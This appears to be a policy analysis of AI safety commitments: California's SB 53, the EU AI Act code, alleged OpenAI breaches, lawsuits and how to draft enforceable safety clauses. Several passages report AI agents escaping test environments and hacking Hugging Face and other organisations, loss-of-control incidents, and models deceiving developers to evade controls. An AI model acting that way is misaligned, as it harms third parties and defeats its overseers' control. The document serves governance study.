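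Whistleblower protection partly fills the gap. Staff who assess or manage safety risks can report a breach of SB 53 to the attorney general, and the company may not retaliate. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. An employee is better placed than any reader of a system card to know that a test never happened. But a breach can stay hidden for a long time if the few people who know about it are loyal or afraid.

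*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, takes a more favourable view. It describes the law as a way to gather evidence for later policy, since companies hold most of the expertise and regulators could easily write bad rules too early. This is a good argument for letting companies design their own frameworks but a weaker one for omitting audits, which would produce better evidence than the companies' own summaries.

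### Signing a code to show compliance

In the EU, by contrast, the AI Act itself imposes the duties. Suppliers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, give information to businesses that build on their models, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. If a model poses systemic risk, the supplier must also test it, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

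Duties such as "assess and reduce the risks" are vague, so independent experts wrote a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, that spells out ways to meet them. Under its safety chapter, signatories commit to writing a framework much like those promised at Seoul, sending the AI Office a report on each model before release and, with some exceptions, bringing in outside evaluators.

A signatory can rely on the code to show that it complies with the Act. A company that doesn't sign has the same duties but must convince the Commission that its own methods are adequate. The Act also requires the Commission to consider commitments made under the code when it sets a fine, so signing may reduce the penalty, though a signatory that ignores the code gains no protection.

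The EU's AI Act avoids a problem with New Zealand's charter, whose demands agencies could escape by not signing. A company that doesn't sign the Act's code of practice must still meet its duties under the Act, though it can use a different method. Meta declined to sign in 2025 and xAI signed only the safety chapter, but the Act still applies to both. Sign-up is therefore a less important measure for the code than for the charter.

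The code's advantage for the public is less obvious, because signatories send most of what they write to the AI Office. They are asked to publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only where that helps to assess or reduce systemic risks. The European public may therefore know less than the Californian public, even if European regulators know more than Californian ones.

### Alleged breaches of SB 53

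The first known accusation came in February 2026, less than six weeks after SB 53 took effect. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk. The safeguards were meant to stop a model from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research.

OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework, according to Fortune (2026). It conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and pointed to its safety report for the model, which stated that a high cybersecurity rating did not by itself require the extra safeguards. A weakness of using a company's own text as the legal standard is that the company can explain afterwards what an unclear rule meant, and a court might have to decide whether the explanation is honest.

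In May, OpenAI published a separate document for legal purposes, the Frontier Governance Framework. In it, OpenAI promised to rate each new model from one to three on four risks: cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The EU code lists the same four, so the document probably serves both California and EU law. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that by mid-September OpenAI had released a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra, but had published none of the ratings. The Midas Project alleged at least three breaches of the California law in 2026.

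OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, and it said the newer document explained how its practices fit the regulations. But the older framework has no category for loss of control, so an assessment under it could not have produced that rating. On the published facts, this looks like a stronger case than February's, because checking whether a system card contains a rating requires no interpretation.

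The attorney general is not known to have brought a case over either accusation. The maximum penalty for three violations would be $3 million, which is very little for a company of OpenAI's size. A finding that OpenAI had broken its own safety rules would probably hurt it more.

### The July hack and California's lawsuit

In the most serious failure so far, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The incident did not trigger SB 53's reporting rules, and OpenAI disclosed it voluntarily, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

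The reason lies in the definition of a "critical safety incident", which has four branches:

1. Someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and the result is death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a model, and the result is death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

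Agents that spend more than two days attacking another company without hurting anyone or causing $1 billion of damage do not meet the first three. The fourth might cover some such attacks, but a company could dispute nearly every part of it. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, now calls the omission a mistake. OpenAI has asked California to strengthen the law, although it opposed an earlier version.

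The attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September, served OpenAI with a subpoena on 30 September and sued on 16 November. The California Attorney General's office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* invokes the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance statute. Its title page does not cite SB 53. SB 53 could still play a supporting part, because the Unfair Competition Law forbids "unlawful" business practices as well as unfair and fraudulent ones, which lets a plaintiff sue over breaches of other statutes. But the suit's legal basis does not depend on SB 53, and Bonta seeks penalties under the older Unfair Competition Law.

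Bonta argues in the suit that OpenAI's safety assurances were deceptive, and that it told the public its experiments were under strict control while it missed signs that agents had escaped. A company's voluntary statements can therefore have legal consequences even where no AI law makes them binding. OpenAI told the Associated Press that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that it has since published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards (Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

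Penalties under the Unfair Competition Law are $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, so the total depends on how a court counts violations. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents of lost control but had disclosed only 27. If each of 80 incidents were one violation by each of the two defendants, the total would be 80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000. If the court instead counted each person misled by a false assurance, the penalty for misleading a million people would be $2.5 billion per defendant. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged violations, and he is seeking a court order requiring it to change its practices. That order could matter more than the fine.

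The complaint's most useful claim is that an investigation found 80 incidents, while OpenAI had disclosed 27. If this is right, reading system cards would not have revealed the difference.

Private groups can't sue for SB 53's penalties, so they have used the same older law. In November, Public Citizen and three other organisations filed a complaint against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and the SpaceX companies that now develop xAI's models. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) seeks court orders, not money. No court has ruled on either case, so they show only what a plaintiff can attempt under ordinary law.

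### The EU's planned investigations

The European Commission has been able to investigate and fine suppliers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information in October, after both companies disclosed that agents had broken out of tests and hacked other organisations. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal investigations could open that month or in January (cited in Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

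Both incidents happened during testing, and the AI Act exempts research. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagreed about whether the Act covered them. People familiar with the Commission's thinking suggested that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment. That argument is plausible when a company already sells models in the EU and must manage their risks, but less so when the incident involves an experimental model that nobody outside the company can use.

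California's SB 53 avoids part of this problem by explicitly mentioning internal use, but its definition of an incident did not cover the hack. The European law has vaguer duties and much larger fines, and its regulator can demand information before deciding whether anyone broke a rule. The regulator has not fined any developer under these powers.

### Washington's voluntary framework

An executive order of June 2026 called for a "voluntary framework" under which developers would give the federal government access to their strongest models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. On its face, the arrangement is not binding, requires no publication and carries no penalty.

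On 12 June, however, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models by using export controls, which restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners. Anthropic restored the models on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) calls the result licensing in practice.

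I think that is a fair description of the incentives. A developer that has watched a rival lose its best products for 19 days will not treat a request for early access as optional. But export controls existed before the framework, and two cases in one summer don't show that every future model needs permission. A normal licensing system would also have published criteria and a way to appeal. The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to disclose information about the framework, so the public cannot tell which companies participate in it, what the government tests or what would lead it to block a release.

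The episode is the clearest case of a government making a frontier developer withdraw a model, and the legal basis was not a published safety commitment. A government can stop a release effectively without being transparent about it, and may do so for national security aims that have little to do with the risks a company's framework covers.

### Do companies promise less when promises bind?

A company that can be fined for breaking its own rules has a reason to write fewer rules or make them vague. New York City's employers had a similar reason to withhold bias audits. The incentive is particularly direct under SB 53, because a developer with an ambitious framework has more to breach than one with a modest framework. A more careful company could therefore face more legal risk.

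There is little evidence for this objection. Anthropic dropped its unconditional promise to pause training less than two months after SB 53 took effect, which is consistent with it. But Anthropic and OpenAI had already loosened parts of their frameworks before the law passed, and competition explains those changes at least as well. In the same revision, Anthropic also added risk reports, which give the attorney general more statements to check for accuracy. A company that only wanted to reduce its legal exposure would have been unlikely to add them.

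OpenAI's two frameworks suggest how a company could keep its ambitious promises in one document and its enforceable ones in another. Three months after the Midas Project used the Preparedness Framework against it, OpenAI published a separate document for regulators. This separation may not work, because SB 53 defines a framework as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk, and the Preparedness Framework seems to fit that definition too. The new document was not weaker in every respect, since it added loss of control. If the Midas Project is right, the problem was that OpenAI did less than the new document promised.

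SB 53 limits the incentive for large developers to weaken their commitments. They must all address the same ten subjects, justify material changes in public, and not mislead people about catastrophic risk whatever their frameworks say. A developer can still set a high threshold for action. The EU's approach is more robust because a company must assess and reduce risks even if its own framework is weak.

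A researcher could test the objection by counting the specific, checkable promises in each framework before and after January 2026. Developers with revenue below $500 million, which SB 53 does not require to follow a published framework, would provide a comparison, although they are few and differ from the largest companies in other ways. New York's law will apply to mostly the same companies from January 2027, so it will add little to the comparison.

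## Design features that make a commitment bind

California and the EU have made some company promises enforceable, but how a promise is written and who checks it can also make it hard to escape. The table compares eleven design features across four government regimes and the Seoul commitments that AI companies signed. "Partly" means a feature covers only some bodies or systems, or that officials can easily avoid it.

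| Feature | New Zealand charter | UK standard | Canadian directive | US federal rules | Seoul commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public list of who must comply | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Written reasons for leaving a system out | No | No | No | Partly | No |
| Dated deliverable | No | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Common template and central collection | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
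| Named official | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Dedicated money and staff | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | Companies' own |
| Approval or spending that depends on compliance | No | Partly | Partly | No | No |
| Stop-use rule with public waivers | No | No | No | Yes | Partly |
| Outside checker free to publish | Once | Partly | Partly | Partly | No |
| Penalty | No | No | On paper | No | No |
| Version history | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | No |
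| Result | 29 signatories; one agency-wide list found | 136 records | At least 28 assessments | 3,611 inventory entries; five uses known to have stopped by the deadline | At least 10 of 16 published a framework by about the deadline |

Five regimes are too few to isolate which features made commitments bind. Eleven features that are each either present or absent could combine in 2,048 ways, and governments introduced several at once. The White House's 2024 memorandum, for example, combined three. Public attention to AI was also growing throughout. The judgements below therefore rest mostly on what happened around a single feature, such as a burst of publication just before a deadline.

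### Who must comply, and for which systems

Nobody can calculate a publication rate without a public list of who must comply. Lawrence, Cui and Ho (2023), in *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance*, found that the early US rules did not settle which bodies counted as agencies. The researchers had to build their own lists, of 41 agencies for one duty and up to 220 for another. Officials who wanted to comply also had to work out which bodies the rules covered.

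After a first version of the study came out in December 2022, at least eight agencies posted an inventory or an explanation. Nearly all the agencies known to have published an inventory were large ones over whose finances the White House budget office has extra authority. A list of public bodies that have not published probably works best when someone with power over them reads it. The evidence for this feature is moderate because neither this case nor Australia's corrected list separates the effect of the list from that of the publicity.

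There is little evidence that requiring agencies to give written reasons for exclusions changes their decisions. US agencies often pasted in a stock sentence, though even that helped outsiders spot inconsistent labels. The requirement works only if agencies must justify each exclusion with a reason specific to that system.

### Deadlines, templates and staff

Commitments to deliver something by a set date have the best record. British and Canadian departments and five AI companies all rushed to publish just before a deadline. According to Stanford RegLab, 19 of the 24 main US agencies posted their 2024 AI plans on time and the other five did so within weeks. Of eleven other large agencies, only three met the same deadline and three more followed soon after, perhaps because the White House follows the main agencies more closely.

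A body can also move its own deadline. The UK technology department had promised to act on recommendations from the Public Accounts Committee, which examines government spending, most of them by early 2026. In May it postponed most of the dates to the autumn or later, largely because of resources, according to Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary* (2026), a summary of the department's letter. Deadlines are effective at getting documents produced, but there is much less evidence that they change systems.

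Templates help because they turn a value into a question that somebody must answer. New Zealand's charter and Canada's directive both require agencies to explain decisions and arrange peer review, but *The Algorithm Charter has yet to develop into the world-class framework* notes that only the directive specifies what a sufficient explanation contains and who is qualified to review. Canada has published far more assessments than New Zealand, but it also has a mandate, so the evidence for templates alone is moderate at best. A central collection of statements costs little and lets outsiders find gaps. Without one, the Australian researchers had to search for statements one website at a time.

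Stanford RegLab found that 94% of large US agencies had publicly identified a Chief AI Officer, but 89% of all the officers identified already had another main job. Some New Zealand agencies told Taylor Fry that signing the charter had made algorithms more visible to executives and given data teams licence to raise concerns early. Having senior officials sign a commitment could plausibly have these effects, but the evidence is the agencies' own accounts.

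There is fairly strong evidence that a lack of money and staff holds agencies back. About two thirds of the US plans that Stanford RegLab examined named barriers to responsible use, most often a lack of resources, expertise and technical infrastructure. Yet 65% of agencies had not specifically asked for AI funding in their 2025 budget requests. New Zealand's Stats NZ also lacked the resources to finish its reforms. The effect of funding alone is unknown, because no regime has added money and changed nothing else.

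### Approval, checking and penalties

China ties approval to compliance most firmly. Its register held 5,822 algorithms from 3,787 organisations by November 2025, according to Pi and colleagues, and some app stores refuse new apps without a registration number. There is strong evidence that such a requirement produces filings, although Shenzhen also pays companies up to 1 million yuan for each registered algorithm. It is less clear that the filings are accurate, because Pi and colleagues are unsure that officials can verify so much technical detail. The British version, a question on a spending form, is too weak to test whether tying approval to compliance works.

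A stop-use rule is the only feature in the table that directly targets what agencies do, but the evidence for it is weak because the only full example is recent. It is unclear whether the rule caused any of the few known retirements around the American deadline. Public waivers had even less effect because agencies found easier ways to avoid the requirements.

Outside checkers often find faults, but agencies do not always correct them. The Dutch auditors failed six algorithms, and all six stayed in use. Outside checks do not need to be expensive. Some experts told Taylor Fry that New Zealand could copy its archives authority, which audits agencies' record-keeping every five years. Even if the audits were non-binding, agencies would know in advance that they would be checked.

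There is almost no evidence on fines for agencies, and New York City's hiring law shows that fines achieve little when enforcement depends on complaints.

A version history exposes unannounced deletions, as Homeland Security's July inventory illustrates, but it has not been shown to change conduct. China requires companies to report changes within ten working days, whereas a British public body decides for itself which changes are substantial enough to record.

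### Rules that require a plan

Under most of these regimes, an organisation must study its own risks and write down what it will do. Regulation scholars call this management-based regulation. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, contrast it with rules that prescribe a technology and rules that set a level of performance. They recommend it where results are hard to measure and the regulated organisations differ too much for one technical rule. Both conditions hold for AI, since no government collects error rates from every agency, and a benefits model and a chatbot have little in common.

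In their model, an organisation decides whether to plan and then whether to carry out the plan. Let *C* be the cost of planning, *M* the organisation's own gain or loss from carrying out the plan, and E(*M*) the value of *M* it expects before planning. *P₁* is the expected penalty for not planning, and *P₂* the expected penalty for planning and then doing nothing. The organisation plans if E(*M*) + *P₁* > *C*, and follows through if *M* + *P₂* > 0.

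Coglianese and Lazer use the example of a firm with a 10% chance of discovering a saving of $1 million, so E(*M*) is $100,000. If planning costs $60,000 (an invented figure), the firm would plan even without a rule. Now suppose a regulator will make the firm act on whatever it finds, and there is also a 10% chance of finding a problem that costs $2 million to fix. E(*M*) falls to $100,000 − $200,000 = −$100,000. Planning now has an expected loss of $160,000, so the firm would plan only if the penalty for not planning were higher than that.

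An AI developer's planning includes testing its models for dangerous abilities. If a bad result forces a delay but nothing requires the test, the company has a reason to test less. A promise to stop therefore needs a separate duty to test, with a consequence for not testing. Canada's questionnaire has a milder version of this problem, because not knowing an answer can lower the risk score.

Management-based rules elsewhere have had mixed results. Massachusetts requires firms that use large quantities of toxic chemicals to plan reductions but not to carry them out, and about 80% of surveyed facilities reported doing at least some of what they had planned. That figure is self-reported, and the law was designed around changes that would pay for themselves. US food regulators required fish processors to plan for contamination and to follow their plans. Three years later, most of the plans still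 did not comply with the rules. Inspectors came once a year, and about half the time the product line they had chosen to inspect was not running.

Meat plants had government inspectors on site continuously, but they could judge only whether a plant followed its plan, not whether the plan was good. Officials in the two largest inspection offices thought reviewing every plan could take up to five more years. An AI regulator with a few hundred frameworks and system cards to read could have the same problem, since most of the people best able to judge them work for the AI companies.

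Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes Not Guardrails*, recommend management-based regulation for AI. They cite lower levels of toxic air pollution in states with planning laws, and less foodborne illness after planning became compulsory for food producers. Results for Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary programme, were less encouraging, which suggests that compulsion matters. But Coglianese and Nash, in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, considered the gains from such strategies too small and unreliable for environmental protection to depend mainly on them.

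### From agencies to AI developers

A president or cabinet can order government agencies to comply, ask why they have not, and cut their budgets. AI developers have no common superior except the law, and each loses customers if it pauses while a rival does not. But they have the engineers and money that many agencies lack, and they release few enough products for outsiders to count. If a company launches 12 models in a year and publishes system cards for 9, anyone can calculate that its publication rate is 75% and name the missing three, whereas no British minister could calculate the equivalent rate for government departments.

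| Feature | Likely force for AI developers | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Public list of who must comply | Stronger | There are few frontier developers, though newcomers can appear between updates |
| Written reasons for exclusion | Stronger | A company can explain a handful of omitted models individually |
| Dated deliverable | Stronger | A public release fixes the date |
| Template and central collection | Stronger | Readers could compare every company's documents |
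| Named official | Weaker | The official answers to executives who want the release |
| Money and staff | Weaker | A shortage is seldom what holds a large developer back |
| Spending approval | Weaker | No government controls the budget, so a gate would need a licence |
| Stop-use rule | Weaker if voluntary | Rivals gain while one company pauses |
| Outside checker | Mixed | Companies can respond quickly, but also limit or revoke access |
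| Penalty | Stronger if large | A fine takes money from owners instead of moving it within government |
| Version history | Stronger | Outsiders can archive a few frameworks easily |

These ratings are predictions based on the differences between the two settings, since few of the features have been properly tested on AI companies. Most of the features that become stronger for AI companies concern publication, while the one aimed directly at conduct becomes weaker. A voluntary scheme for these companies could therefore have a very high publication rate and still fail when complying would mean giving up a launch.

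Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea behind frontier safety frameworks, accepts much of this. His Carnegie Endowment primer, *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), describes promises under which a company would delay a model if the required safeguards were not ready. He did not expect voluntary promises to stop companies racing for large commercial rewards in the long run. He expected companies to experiment for a year or two and then increasingly use industry standards and outside audits, and he thought regulation could follow in as little as about two years. California's law took effect after sixteen months, but independent evaluators only began to get sustained access to companies towards the end of 2026, so legislators had less experience of auditing to draw on than he had hoped.

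### Redrafting a vague promise

Google DeepMind's 2024 safety framework shows how much discretion a commitment can leave to the organization that makes it. If a model reached a warning score before the safeguards were ready, Google "would put on hold further deployment or development, or implement additional protocols". The framework's example of such a protocol was a more precise warning test. The framework aimed to prevent the release of any dangerous model without "appropriate" safeguards, which the company would determine case by case. Google has since revised the framework, so the clause serves here only as an example.

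The redraft below replaces each loose part with something that an outsider could check. The scores, periods and safeguards are invented.

| Part of the promise | How a company could escape it | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| A warning score | Readers know neither the test nor the score | A named evaluator runs a specified test before release; the threshold is 50% |
| Hold, "or implement additional protocols" | Running another test satisfies the promise | No release, and no customer access after 72 hours |
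| "Appropriate" safeguards | The company decides what is appropriate | Two safeguards listed in an annex |
| No stated end to the pause | The company can restart when it likes | The evaluator confirms in writing that both safeguards work |
| No duty to tell anyone | A kept promise and a broken one look the same | The company publishes the score and the date of the test |
| No rule on exceptions or changes | The company can rewrite the clause just before a launch | Public waivers, and 90 days' notice of changes |

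The first safeguard in the annex could be that outside testers, given 200 hours, fail to get prohibited help from the model. The second could be that the company stores the model's weights at a stated level of the security guidelines published by RAND, a research institute. The whole clause might then read:

> Before we give any customer access to a new model, the evaluator named in Annex A will run the biology test described there. If the model scores 50% or more, we will not release it, and we will end any existing customer access within 72 hours. We will restore access only when the evaluator has confirmed in writing that both safeguards in Annex A work. We will publish the score and test date on the day of release, or within five working days if we hold the model back. The evaluator may state publicly, without our approval, whether we have kept this clause. Our chief executive may suspend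 the clause for up to 30 days by publishing the reason on the same day. Any change takes effect 90 days after we publish it, and earlier versions will stay online.

Anyone could now detect several breaches without inside access, such as a model on sale with no published score, or one on sale with a score of 60% and neither a confirmation nor a waiver. Only the evaluator could detect a false score, so the clause includes its freedom to publish.

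Developers already want a way out of their commitments, so the waiver may be less of a concession than it looks. Karnofsky suggested that early voluntary commitments could contain an escape clause for when a rival that ignores the rules is about to build a more capable model. If a company decides privately that this has happened, outsiders can't check the decision. They can more easily dispute a waiver issued as a dated public notice that names the reason. The notice would expire after 30 days unless the chief executive signed another.

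The clause has a large gap because it applies only once customers have access to a model. It would not have covered the OpenAI agents that broke out of a test in July 2026. To cover such cases, the drafters would have to require the test before the company's own staff let a model act on the internet. Outsiders cannot see when that happens, so the evaluator would need continuing access to the company's records.

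The redraft also replaces the danger with a test score. The Carnegie Endowment primer's example of the danger is a model that gives a malicious person with a college education, about $50,000 and six months a better than 10% chance of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. Nobody can run that experiment, so companies use easier tests. A model may do well on them by remembering answers from its training data, or badly because testers prompted it poorly. An outsider could tell whether the company had broken the clause, but not whether a model that scored 49% was safe.

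### The case for flexible commitments

The best reason to hesitate before making every promise binding is that early promises may prove misguided. AI companies only began publishing risk frameworks in late 2023, and Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, warned that many of their tests and safeguards could look ill-conceived after another year or two of learning. He favours releasing risk policies early and improving them repeatedly, much as companies do with their products. A precise clause can force a company to spend effort on an obsolete test, and a company that fears this may publish nothing until it is certain.

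Precise duties also encourage box-ticking. Lawrence and colleagues found that US agencies had turned requirements into perfunctory checklists, and they warned that a tracked measure stops being a reliable sign of good practice once it becomes the goal. Coglianese and Lazer point out that inspectors can't tell who has complied if a regulator asks for "appropriate" procedures, but a regulator that specifies everything loses the benefit of organisations' knowledge of their own risks.

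Coglianese and Lazer's model supports the worry that making promises binding will make them weaker, though there is little direct evidence from AI companies. Strict terms may also reduce the number of signatories. One experienced New Zealand agency did not sign even a loose charter because it doubted that it could comply, and Meta refused to sign the EU's code. Having fewer signatories may be acceptable for agencies, since a strict charter that changes how six agencies treat people probably does more good than a loose one that changes nothing at twenty-nine. It is a bigger problem for AI companies if the danger is a catastrophe, because one careless developer outside the scheme could cause it. This problem mostly goes away once a law covers everyone, as the EU's does.

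Much of the disagreement disappears if a commitment is strict about some terms and flexible about others. Publishing on time, keeping old versions, giving reasons for exceptions and letting evaluators speak don't require a mature science of AI risk, so those terms can be strict from the first day. The choice of test and threshold can stay open to revision, as in US food regulation, where a general rule is binding but firms may depart from the detailed guidance if they can show that their own method works. Coglianese and Lazer note that firms may come to treat such guidance as compulsory anyway.

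A clause can also have an expiry date. If the biology test in the redraft lapsed after a year, and the company could not release a new model until it had published a replacement and the evaluator's opinion of it, the company would have to revise the test regularly. It could not keep an obsolete test through neglect or drop an inconvenient one unnoticed.
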